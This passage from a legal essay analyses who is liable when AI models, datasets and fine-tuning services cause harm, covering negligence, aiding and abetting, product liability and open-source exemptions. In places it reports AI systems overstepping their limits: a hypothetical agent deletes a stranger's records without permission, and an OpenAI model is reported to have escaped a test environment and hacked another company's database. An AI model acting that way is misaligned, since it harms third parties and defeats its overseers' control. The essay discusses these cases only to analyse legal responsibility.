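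The article defends negligence partly for its breadth. Negligence covers stolen weights, models that a company uses only internally, and open releases without a commercial motive, which product liability probably misses. It also lets a court weigh the benefits of publishing against the loss of control. Ramakrishnan points out that published weights may help people defend against cyberattacks as well as carry them out. Publishing a model with hacking abilities might therefore be careless while such abilities are rare but reasonable once they are common. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that only application builders should be liable, but leaves open how far a developer should be liable for misuse and suggests that judges may sometimes need to limit the duty.

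Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because the developer has not failed to take any reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid remarked that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour impossible to predict or prevent; the companies said they had taken reasonable precautions.

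The argument about bankruptcy is less convincing on its own figures. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Since the developer cannot lose more than it has, strict liability would give it these expected costs, in millions of dollars:

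- basic: 10 + 1% of 5,000 = 60;
- advanced: 50 + 0.5% of 5,000 = 75;
- comprehensive: 200 + 0.1% of 5,000 = 205.

A purely self-interested developer would choose the basic programme. Negligence law would give it a reason to choose the advanced programme if courts accepted that as reasonable care, because it could then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, whose extra $150 million prevents an average of $800 million in further damage. A developer facing that standard would still do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Fear of punitive damages or a ruined reputation might change that decision, but Ramakrishnan is right to conclude that tort law cannot replace safety regulation. The threat of a huge judgment gives a charity with a few thousand dollars in the bank even less additional reason to take care.

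Proof is also a problem. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide, a jury should be free to infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. In version B this would spare the stranger an expensive investigation, but the jury could not tell from the malfunction whether the labelling firm, the company or the service was at fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that foreseeability may establish that somebody owed a duty without showing how to divide the fault.

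### Foreseeable in kind but not in detail

Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that ordinary people cannot predict how AI systems will go wrong, while their makers could learn to do so but have the least incentive to try. People expect others to behave roughly as they would themselves, and language models sound human enough that people expect the same of them. But a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian because it had not learned that people cross roads away from crossings, and Anthropic's Claude stocked an office vending machine with tungsten cubes when the company let it run the machine. Rane calls AI behaviour "foreseeably unforeseeable" and thinks that makers, who know this, should not benefit from the public's surprise.

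Under Rane's proposal, courts would presume that AI behaves differently and less predictably than people, and that nobody should use it where a decision could seriously harm someone. A maker could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough studies of its model's behaviour, having outsiders test it on realistic uses, making the data and code available for checking, and reviewing the model again before anyone uses it for a new purpose. Rane overstates current secrecy by claiming that the main companies reveal no such tests, since OpenAI and others publish safety reports on their models. The new review would be hard to require for open weights, because the company doesn't know what the new uses are, and the service or customer who does know may be unable to afford a thorough study.

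Liability can still create bad incentives. Ramakrishnan observes that a company's tests can become evidence against it, both of what its model can do and of what the company knew. *Operational Agency* notes that plaintiffs can already use a manufacturer's internal safety reports in this way. Open release worsens the problem, because a hosted service can log how people use a model, while the victims of a cyberattack may never discover which downloaded model the attacker used. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to release its model openly, even though that is riskier. Negligence law partly counteracts this incentive, since a jury may find the choice careless, but only if the victims can first identify the model.

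Negligence law usually requires makers to foresee the general type of harm, not the exact events that lead to it. The couple in *Thompson* did not need to foresee the storm, the path of the trampoline or the driver's swerve. It was enough that a loose object near a road might cause a crash. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents complicate liability because they weaken both the user's control over what happens and the developer's ability to anticipate it. This is a serious problem for predicting particular actions, but a much smaller one for predicting types of harm. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) similarly argues that invented legal citations are a foreseeable engineering risk, even though a lawyer cannot tell in advance which citation a model will invent.

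It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the type of harm. "Software may do something unwanted" is so broad that every accident would be foreseeable, while "the agent will delete these records on Tuesday" is so narrow that none would be. A sensible description identifies a danger that someone could take a particular precaution against. "An agent with access to files may delete some without permission" meets this test, because developers can check for it and users can restrict access. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases, so a company publishing an agent in 2026 could hardly call version B unforeseeable in that sense.

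The date of release matters because a court judges care by what people could have known at the time. Ramakrishnan reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. A company that published weights in 2023 had much less reason to expect such behaviour, and its model may still be in use. Developers who release models after that incident will find it harder to treat such an escape as unimaginable, though they may still be unable to predict how the next one will happen.

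### The cheapest precaution

Some economists and lawyers would place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In its comments on a draft guide to misuse from the US standards agency NIST, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) uses this idea to argue against broad liability for developers of general-purpose models, because they often cannot control what others build, while the firm that deploys a system knows its purpose and its users. In version B, the customer could have kept the agent away from the shared database in a few minutes, but the company did not know the database existed.

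But who the cheapest avoider is depends on the precaution. If the company could correct a dangerous tendency before release for $100,000, and 500 businesses would otherwise each spend $1,000 guarding against it, correcting it upstream saves $400,000. Preventing an accident may also take both kinds of care, and then excusing everyone but the cheapest avoider would leave out a necessary precaution. In version A, the fraudster could have prevented the harm at no cost by not committing fraud. But criminals often ignore the threat of a lawsuit or have no money to pay, so it is more useful to compare only the people whose behaviour liability would change.

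ICLE accepts that upstream developers should take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks, given how much control they have over users. It would rather have courts decide this case by case than have regulators presume liability. For a company that publishes its weights, the control it had before release has to count too, as it does for moral responsibility, because some precautions, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, are possible only then.

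## Knowledge and intent: when supplying a tool becomes assisting a wrong

A contributor can be negligent without knowing that anyone will misuse its work. Aiding and abetting is a graver charge: that the contributor knowingly helped someone commit a wrong and should answer for the wrong itself. It can be a crime or the basis of a civil suit. Either way, much depends on the supplier's state of mind, and four possibilities need separating:

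- general knowledge: the company in the invented case knows that some of its many users will commit fraud;
- specific knowledge: the fine-tuning service knows that this particular customer is a fraudster;
- design for the wrong: someone trains a model on scam messages so that it will write better ones;
- encouragement: someone advertises a model to fraudsters or shows them how to use it.

American courts readily hold suppliers liable for encouraging a wrong, but almost never for knowing only that some users will misuse the product. They may treat a product's design as proof of intent, but only if the product has little innocent use. Whether knowing about a specific wrong is enough for liability is disputed. Aiding and abetting, like moral complicity, requires a wrongdoer, so none of this applies to version B.

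### Knowing that some users will do wrong

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man who died in an ISIS attack in Istanbul sued Twitter and other social-media companies under a federal law against aiding terrorism. They said the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms but had not done enough to remove its accounts. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies. As SCOTUSblog reports, Justice Thomas wrote that creating a platform "is not culpable" merely because terrorists can use it, since they can also use phones and email. The companies' algorithms had also recommended ISIS content, but the Court did not consider this substantial assistance, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

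Two years later, the Court rejected a similar argument from Mexico, which had sued seven American gun makers whose weapons reached drug cartels through crooked dealers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. Kagan had "little doubt" that illegal sales took place and that the makers knew it. But Mexico had not named the dealers, and the makers sold to independent distributors rather than to dealers, on the same terms whether the guns then went to honest dealers or crooked ones.

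According to Kagan's opinion, failing to prevent a crime rarely counts as aiding it unless the supplier had a separate duty to act. A plaintiff who alleges help with a whole category of crimes, rather than a particular one, must show that the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

The charity and the company both look like ordinary merchants in this sense. The charity is about as far from the fraudster as a gun maker is from a trafficker, with two independent businesses in between. The company may be able to make fraud harder, but in *Taamneh* the Court held that a supplier that merely knows about bad actors is not an accomplice, even if it could do more to stop them.

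Neither case decides whether such a supplier was careless. Mexico argued aiding and abetting because a federal statute protects gun makers from ordinary negligence claims over criminal misuse. That statute does not protect AI developers. State courts also decide most injury claims under state law and may take a broader view of who counts as an accomplice.

### Knowing who the wrongdoer is

Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which sold morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which over a year came to at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on the biggest orders and pressed for more sales, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using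 it as a source. The Supreme Court held that a jury could convict the pharmacy.

The pharmacy did more than knowingly supply a wrongdoer, so the case leaves open whether knowledge of a particular wrongdoer is enough to make a sale count as assistance. Kagan thought it "far from clear" that merely selling to known rogue dealers could ever count.

The Court came closer to the question in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent it 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to share copyrighted files illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and said that this ended 98% of the infringement it had identified. It cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the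 music companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court overturned the verdict. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended the infringement, and that knowing which accounts were involved was not enough. They said a plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or "tailored" the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

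Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the two-part rule. Sotomayor wrote that in ordinary tort law, a court can infer intent from near-certain knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, knowing that the other person will shoot somebody with it, may have intentionally aided the shooting without wanting anyone hurt. Cox lacked that kind of knowledge because a notice identified only a connection, which anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, could have used. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would protect a provider even if it sold a connection to a customer who said another company had cut him off for piracy.

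If the customer's training examples show a fraud in preparation, the fine-tuning service in version A has the knowledge that Cox lacked, because it knows who the customer is and can read what the customer wants the model to learn. *Cox* would not protect the service, because that decision concerns copyright, and fraud victims would rely on the common-law test that Sotomayor described. They would still have to overcome Kagan's doubts about sales on ordinary terms. But the practical argument for sparing Cox from liability is weak here, because cutting off an internet connection can harm a whole family or a hospital, while refusing to tune a scam model affects only the fraudster.

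### Encouraging the wrong

The defendants in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005) distributed software that let people share files directly with one another. The software had lawful uses, but the companies promoted it as a tool for copying music and films without permission. As Sotomayor recounts, they advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to filter out infringing files, and earned more as people used the software more. Under the inducement rule the Court adopted, anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement if clear statements or other active steps show that object.

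The missing filters were only supporting evidence, since a failure to prevent infringement does not establish inducement by itself. According to the case summary in the Supreme Court Reporter (2009), ordinary technical support and product updates are not enough either. By analogy, an open-weight developer faces little legal risk from answering strangers' bug reports. But if it publishes sample prompts for imitating a bank's security emails, or courts customers whom other services have banned for fraud, it gives victims' lawyers the evidence of intent they need.

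Anyone who is careful about what they say can easily avoid inducement. The leaders of the deepfake project that Widder and colleagues studied publicly condemned non-consensual pornography. A court looking for encouragement would find mostly that condemnation, regardless of how the leaders used pornographers' crash reports.

### Copyright and the dataset curator

*Cox* and *Grokster* are about secondary liability, or liability for someone else's infringement. Someone who copies a work is directly liable even if they didn't know it was wrong. The musician George Harrison had to pay for "My Sweet Lord" even though the court accepted that he had copied an older song subconsciously.

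Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, apply this strict rule to the AI supply chain. A curator chooses which sources to copy into a dataset, and so is a direct infringer if the copying was unlawful, even without knowing that a particular work was under copyright. Fair use, the American exception for some unauthorised copying, may still excuse it. The same reasoning covers those who pretrain or fine-tune a model, because they choose the data too, but not a business that merely installs a finished model. The rule is harder to apply to a curator who publishes only a list of links, because the published file contains no copies.

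A curator whose own data is lawful could still be secondarily liable for infringement by others. Lee and colleagues suggest that someone who supplies data for a model, knowing that people will use it for blatant infringement, might be liable, as advertising agencies have been for running lawful advertisements for pirated records. Close ties between contributors could also support liability. Stability AI donated computing power to the academic group that trained the image model Stable Diffusion and to the non-profit that made its labelled datasets. On suitable facts, a court might treat such a gift as part of an informal bargain. But courts have been wary of extending liability to people too far removed from the infringement, and one dismissed claims against investors in the video site Veoh because the investors lacked the necessary knowledge or control.

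*Cox* has made part of this analysis out of date. The article relied on an older test under which a contributor was liable if it knew of specific infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the majority "seemingly rejected" that test. A curator who merely knows what a developer intends would now probably avoid liability, but one who promotes the dataset as raw material for pirated novels would not. The decision also did not change vicarious liability, which applies to a party that can control the infringement and profits directly from it. Some fine-tuning services meet both conditions, but charities rarely do.

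Unlike a video recorder, which is sold with no films inside, a model may have memorised parts of its training data. If a court regards the weights themselves as a copy of the memorised works, publishing them is direct infringement, and the publisher cannot rely on the model's many lawful uses as a defence under the rule for recorders. The charity could therefore owe damages for copying one novel into its dataset but owe nothing as an accomplice to a fraud that took someone's savings.

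### Designing for the wrong

A product's design can show what its maker intended, but American courts are slow to draw that conclusion. In its suit against American gun makers, Mexico pointed out that some of the guns had Spanish names or pictures from Mexican history, which the cartels prized. The Supreme Court accepted that law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like them too. Lee and colleagues cite a clearer example, a dealer who sold blank cassettes cut to the exact length of Michael Jackson's. Those tapes could also have held other recordings, so it is uncertain whether they would count as tailored to infringement after *Cox*.

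British legislators have instead made it a crime to build or supply one kind of purpose-built tool. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for "facilitating the creation of" them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. "Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the wording can cover tuned weights, purpose-built datasets and tuning services. It would not naturally cover a general dataset such as LAION-5B, in which researchers found abuse images, because nobody compiled it for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence will extend to Scotland and Northern Ireland.

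A supplier can commit this offence without encouraging anyone or wanting any images to be made. Once prosecutors show that the model was purpose-built, a supplier who claims ignorance must prove that they neither knew this nor had reason to suspect it. Separate defences cover police work, the intelligence services and the online-safety regulator Ofcom. A website that stores users' files is not liable if it did not know what a file was when a user uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out. Unlike knowledge of particular accounts in *Cox*, knowledge of a particular model therefore gives such a host a duty to act.

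The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but this offence needs regulations to bring it into force, and in late August the official text still marked it as "prospective". Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* describes a parallel offence in section 99, aimed at "nudification tools" that make fake intimate images.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted a model for, not on what it can do, even though a general image model may be able to produce the same pictures as a purpose-built one. One reason is proof. Someone who fine-tunes a model to make abuse images has no innocent explanation, outside the few jobs with their own defences, while the maker of a general model can offer many. Another is that honest users lose nothing if the tuned model disappears, but illustrators and researchers would lose a great deal if every model that someone could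 misuse were illegal.

A serious objection is that the general developer may have supplied nearly all of the ability, with the tuner adding only a small set of examples, and a child in the pictures suffers the same injury either way. This is a good reason to expect the general developer to take precautions, such as removing sexual material from the training data, but a weaker reason to call it an accomplice. Cases in between are harder, such as when somebody tunes a model for adult pornography and strips out its filters, knowing that some users will use it to make child abuse images. The section doesn't define "for use", so a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the maker expected others to have that purpose.

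### A general model that mostly serves abuse

Suppose a company publishes the weights of an image model meant for illustrators. A year later, a reliable survey shows that 60% of downloads go to people who use the model to make abuse images.

The company would be safe if only the copyright cases applied. When film studios sued over Sony's Betamax video recorder, a lower court found that infringement was its major or most conspicuous use. The Supreme Court still ruled for Sony in 1984 because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses. 40% of the image model's downloads would surely count as substantial lawful use. The British offence would probably not apply either, since the company made the model for illustrators and has not adapted it since.

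Ordinary aiding and abetting is less certain. Kagan wrote of a merchant who knows about misuse in "some fraction" of cases, and a court might hesitate to apply that to a majority. Yet the company still doesn't know who the abusers are. If downloads are independent, the chance that the next ten people are all innocent is

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 9,500. So the company can be practically certain that it is about to help an abuser, while being only 60% sure about any one of the ten. Sotomayor's version of the test asks for near-certainty about specific wrongdoing, and the survey doesn't supply it. This is an uncomfortable result. Among a thousand downloaders the company could expect to help 600 abusers and be an accomplice to none, though a seller who knowingly equipped one of them might be liable.

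The company also has a stronger defence for the first year, when it did not yet know what people were doing with the model. Leaving the download page up after the survey is harder to excuse. The company might call this a mere failure to act, as the Court described the platforms' conduct in *Taamneh*, but every download is also a new supply of the model. Even if a court accepted the company's argument, the victims could sue for negligence, and the survey would be their best evidence that the company could foresee the harm. They would have to show that taking the page down would have made a difference, which is difficult once copies are circulating elsewhere.

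Releasing a second version of the model would be riskier for the company than releasing the first, because it would already have the survey and could no longer say that it had only illustrators in mind. If it also improved the features that abusers had been asking for, or used their downloads to impress investors, a jury could reasonably start to infer that it wanted their business.

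## Whether data and weights are products, and whether free release exempts them

To win a claim for negligence or for aiding a wrong, a victim has to prove something about the contributor's conduct or state of mind. Under product liability, the victim has to prove instead that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This is a form of strict liability, which means that a commercial seller is liable "even though he has exercised all possible care", in the words of the second Restatement of Torts (1965). Courts have extended the rule beyond customers to bystanders whom the maker could have foreseen, so it could help the stranger in version B if an AI model counts as a product. It would help the fraud victims in version A less, because product liability, like negligence, mainly covers injury and property damage.

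The usual justification is that a business can spread the cost of accidents. Suppose the company in the invented case sells access to a file-tidying agent. It tests the agent with reasonable care but misses a flaw that destroys somebody's files once in a million uses, at a cost of $2,000. Over 50 million uses there will be about 50 accidents, costing $100,000 in all, or

$100,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = $0.002

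per use. If the company has to pay, it can raise its price by a fifth of a cent. If it doesn't, 50 people lose $2,000 each.

In practice, American product liability is often less strict than this. In design cases, many courts weigh a product's benefits against its risks, much as they would in a negligence case, though the burden of proof can differ. Ramakrishnan quotes a California jury instruction under which the victim shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that tested its agent carefully but overlooked a safer design could win a negligence case and still lose under this instruction. Ramakrishnan worries that such instructions draw jurors' attention to the finished product and away from how the developer tested and safeguarded it, which may matter more with AI.

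### The mushroom book and the air chart

Two mushroom enthusiasts fell critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them. It said that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. The judges reasoned that strict liability for ideas could deter people from sharing them, which they thought much worse than deterring some inventions. They also refused to make an exception for instruction manuals, because they saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life.

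The enthusiasts had a better argument from cases about aeronautical charts. Several courts had held that a chart, which is only printed information, is a product, so its publisher is strictly liable if, for example, it leaves out the highest ground near a runway. The Ninth Circuit replied that charts are "highly technical tools" and compared them to a compass, which can injure people by leading them over a cliff as well as by exploding in their hands. It said the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. The judges added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be treated like the compass.

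The distinction is less clear than the court suggested, since the enthusiasts used their guide much as a pilot uses a chart. But it identifies two features of charts that are useful when considering AI. People use a chart without weighing its author's opinions, and a chart can be wrong by its own standards.

A file of weights has the first feature more clearly than a chart does. People run weights on a computer rather than read them for ideas, so weights look much more like the compass than the book. But a language model produces words, and some of the harm it does comes from people believing or obeying them. If a model's output wrongly identifies a mushroom as edible, the user is in nearly the same position as the encyclopedia's readers. This problem does not arise in Version B, because the agent deleted the records itself without having to persuade anyone.

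Datasets are harder to classify. The charity's web pages are ordinary writing, and a false statement in one of them doesn't make the collection defective by any standard the charity set. A commercial set of medical scans, each labelled with a diagnosis, is much closer to a chart, because buyers rely on the labels as technical data and a tumour labelled as healthy tissue is an error. So the case for treating a dataset as a product is stronger when its maker offers it for a specific purpose and to a specific standard. A curator can also take on responsibility by vouching for the contents. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the book publisher from *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine that was liable for a defective product it had examined and given a seal of approval.

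Lower courts have not settled whether even ordinary software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in 2025, and a California court that refused to treat social-media platforms as products but let the negligence claims continue.

### When a part injures someone

A model or dataset usually reaches the public inside somebody else's product. Under American law, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

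According to Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, courts have traditionally spared component suppliers from liability when the part is a standard building block that is generally safe, the supplier did not design it for one type of product, another firm adapted it, and the danger came from that firm's specialised use. A maker of ordinary bolts, for example, cannot study every machine that might contain one. Some lawyers prefer a more flexible test, which considers trade custom, who had more expertise, and who could more practically have prevented the defect.

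The charity's general dataset fits the description of a building block fairly well. So does the company's model, if it behaves safely until somebody else trains it badly. But if the original model already tends to delete files without permission, the part itself is arguably defective, and the company cannot avoid liability by pointing out that another firm assembled the product. The fine-tuning service is more likely to be liable for taking part in the integration, especially if it knows what the customer is building and trains the model for that purpose. The labelling firm sells work rather than a part, so the rule hardly fits it unless it also sells finished datasets.

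### Google's alleged part in Character.AI

A federal court applied the component rule to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become deeply attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app before he died by suicide in February 2024. She sued the company that made the app, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed LaMDA, a conversational language model, at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 to start the company. Google later supplied it with cloud computing and, in August 2024, agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that licensed the company's model to Google and brought the founders back.

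The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and on 21 May 2025 she let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was also not prepared to hold, so early in the case, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

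The judge reasoned that if the founders had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public, Google had not supplied a part, just as a drug company supplies nothing to a competitor that copies its label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing. Those allegations, if true, could make Google a component manufacturer. The judge contrasted them with an earlier case in which a firm had designed car seats with the car's maker, which did not count as substantial participation.

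The first version is relevant to anyone who publishes research. Describing a method in a paper that others use to build their own model seems similar to the case of the copied label. Publishing weights is different, because a downstream firm can load the developer's own file. The court in *Garcia* did not decide whether publishing weights counts as supplying a part, since nobody alleged that Character.AI had simply downloaded an open model.

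The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker. Google's internal research had identified dangers in its own models, and its computing services were tailored to one customer, unlike the services in *Taamneh*.

Google denied all of this. Its spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Dawn reported that they did not disclose the terms. Because no jury decided the dispute, the ruling is one trial judge's view of what Garcia would have been entitled to prove.

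Character.AI's later bankruptcy shows why victims want to sue a supplier. In October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million (Siegler 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*). Anyone with a new claim against the company may have to share what is left with its other creditors, while Google can still pay.

### The European directive

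The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's own device or over the internet, and requires every member state to adopt new rules on product liability. The introductory recitals, which guide interpretation, name AI systems as an example of software. They also state that information, the content of an e-book and the mere source code of a program are not products, which is similar to the distinction in *Winter*.

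A running AI system is therefore plainly covered. A weights file on its own is less clearly covered, but it should at least count as a component once somebody builds it into a system, because components can be intangible. The status of datasets is doubtful, because a court could regard training data as a raw material for the model or as mere information, and the directive doesn't clearly favour either reading.

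A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These powers would help a stranger who cannot examine a neural network. In most cases a manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time was insufficient to discover the defect.

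Compensation is available for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. In version B, the stranger could claim if the deleted records were family photographs but not if they were business accounts. The fraud victims in version A could not claim for their lost savings.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

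#### Components and modifications

If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. Whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the other. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes a manufacturer too. Product-safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. Where they do not, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new danger or increases the risk. Training a chat model to operate as an agent with access to files could easily qualify, while adjusting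 its tone to match a customer's letters probably would not.

Whoever modified the product can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part the modification did not affect. This makes sense for a car with new brakes and an old steering wheel, but it is hard to apply to a neural network, where fine-tuning may alter every weight slightly. The fine-tuning service would probably have to run the original and tuned models on the same tasks and show that both deleted files equally often. The company that released the original model would want to show that the tuned model deleted files more often, since it has a defence if the defect probably did not exist at release.

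Modification can also bring an old model under the new rules. If a service takes weights released in 2025 and substantially modifies them in 2027, the modified model is a new product with a new manufacturer.

### What counts as commercial activity

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, which Choi quotes, such software is "by definition not placed on the market". Contributing code to the software or putting it on a public repository does not change this. The exclusion normally covers non-profit organisations too.

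Free release alone does not exempt software, because a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. Under the recitals, software is commercial if it is supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The software must also carry a licence that lets everyone run, study, change and share it, but some open-weight licences forbid certain uses.

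Some companies fall between the hobbyist and the seller because they give away their weights to attract customers to their paid services. The recitals do not specifically mention this case. American law is a little clearer, since the Restatement treats people who provide a product free to promote other commercial activity as commercial distributors. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably covers an open release made for such reasons, but almost certainly does not cover one without any commercial motive. Extending it to noncommercial releases would be awkward, because everyone in the chain of distribution is normally liable for a defective product. A hobbyist who put someone else's free model into a small free app could then be strictly liable for the model's flaws.

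Who pays depends on each party's commercial activity. Suppose a graduate student publishes a free model for sorting pictures, and a firm builds it into a €5-a-month photo app. A flaw in the model destroys a family's pictures, and restoring them costs €3,000. The firm owes the family the whole €3,000, even though it did not create the flaw, and the student owes nothing under the directive. The firm probably can't recover the money from the student under the licence either, since nearly all software licences disclaim any warranty.

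If the model instead came from a company that released it to sell computing services, and a court considers that commercial, the family can claim €3,000 from either the firm or the company. Whichever pays can pursue the other for its share, though the directive lets a firm agree in advance not to pursue a very small software supplier. The family is equally well protected in both cases, but these rules give whoever made the flaw a reason to prevent it only when the release is commercial.

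### Choi's case against an exemption for open source

Bryan Choi, a law professor, thinks that exempting open-source contributors from liability repeats the mistake of charitable immunity. In 1876 a Massachusetts court held that charities were immune from claims for the harm they caused. About forty states adopted this doctrine, but most abandoned it from the 1940s onwards. Courts came to think that doing good did not entitle an organisation to injure people without compensating them, and liability insurance had become easier to buy. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Choi applies the argument to AI models. He thinks people who give something away still owe ordinary care, so liability should not depend on whether a model deserves the label "open source", which is what critics of open-source AI have mostly argued about.

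Choi's preferred comparison is donated food. When charitable immunity disappeared, legislators feared that lawsuits would stop people from donating food to the hungry. California passed a law protecting donors in 1977, every state had one within about ten years, and a federal law followed in 1996. Legislators lowered the standard of care for donors without abolishing it. The federal law protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they cause injury through gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

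Choi also doubts that the firms at the end of the chain can do all the checking. Open-source programs often depend on hundreds of others, and the people who maintain a component may know best how it fails. For example, a single unpaid volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers. Pseudonymous users pressed him to share control, and in 2024 one of them inserted a backdoor. Another programmer happened to notice it before it spread widely.

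This history weighs against complete immunity, but the European exclusion removes only strict liability. A victim can still sue an open-source contributor for negligence under national law, and Choi argues that donors should take due care, not that they should pay for every defect. Strict liability would be hard to justify for the graduate student. The seller of the file-tidying agent could spread its losses by charging a fifth of a cent more per use, but the student charges nothing and so cannot spread losses this way.

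The better reply to Choi is that even liability for carelessness would drive volunteers away. Most have neither insurance nor a company to protect their savings, and defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner. They can also stop contributing at any time, and then nobody repairs the code. The maintainer of XZ Utils was already struggling to keep up with an unpaid hobby. Fear of being sued might have made him more careful about whom he trusted, but it might equally have made him hand over the project sooner. It would not have deterred attackers whose real names nobody knew. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, similarly warned in a 2023 brief that liability for downstream harm would probably burden developers of open AI models disproportionately.

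The history of food donation partly supports this reply. Congress acted partly because Walmart had held back donations for fear of liability, and if a company with lawyers and insurance reacted that way, a student might well do the same. But fear of lawsuits can justify lowering the standard of care as well as removing it. A rule like the one for food donors would protect the student who missed a subtle flaw, but it might not protect the charity if it ignored a specific warning that its dataset contained scam scripts. The victims would still have to prove that the scripts contributed to their loss.

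The argument about volunteers is also weak when applied to a company that releases weights to win customers. Such a company can buy insurance and recover the cost of accidents through its paid services, as any other manufacturer does. If liability made it stop publishing, researchers and small firms would lose a useful model. That loss should count, but courts accept the same kind of loss when strict liability discourages a company from selling another useful product.

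## Dual-use research norms and the withholding of dangerous data

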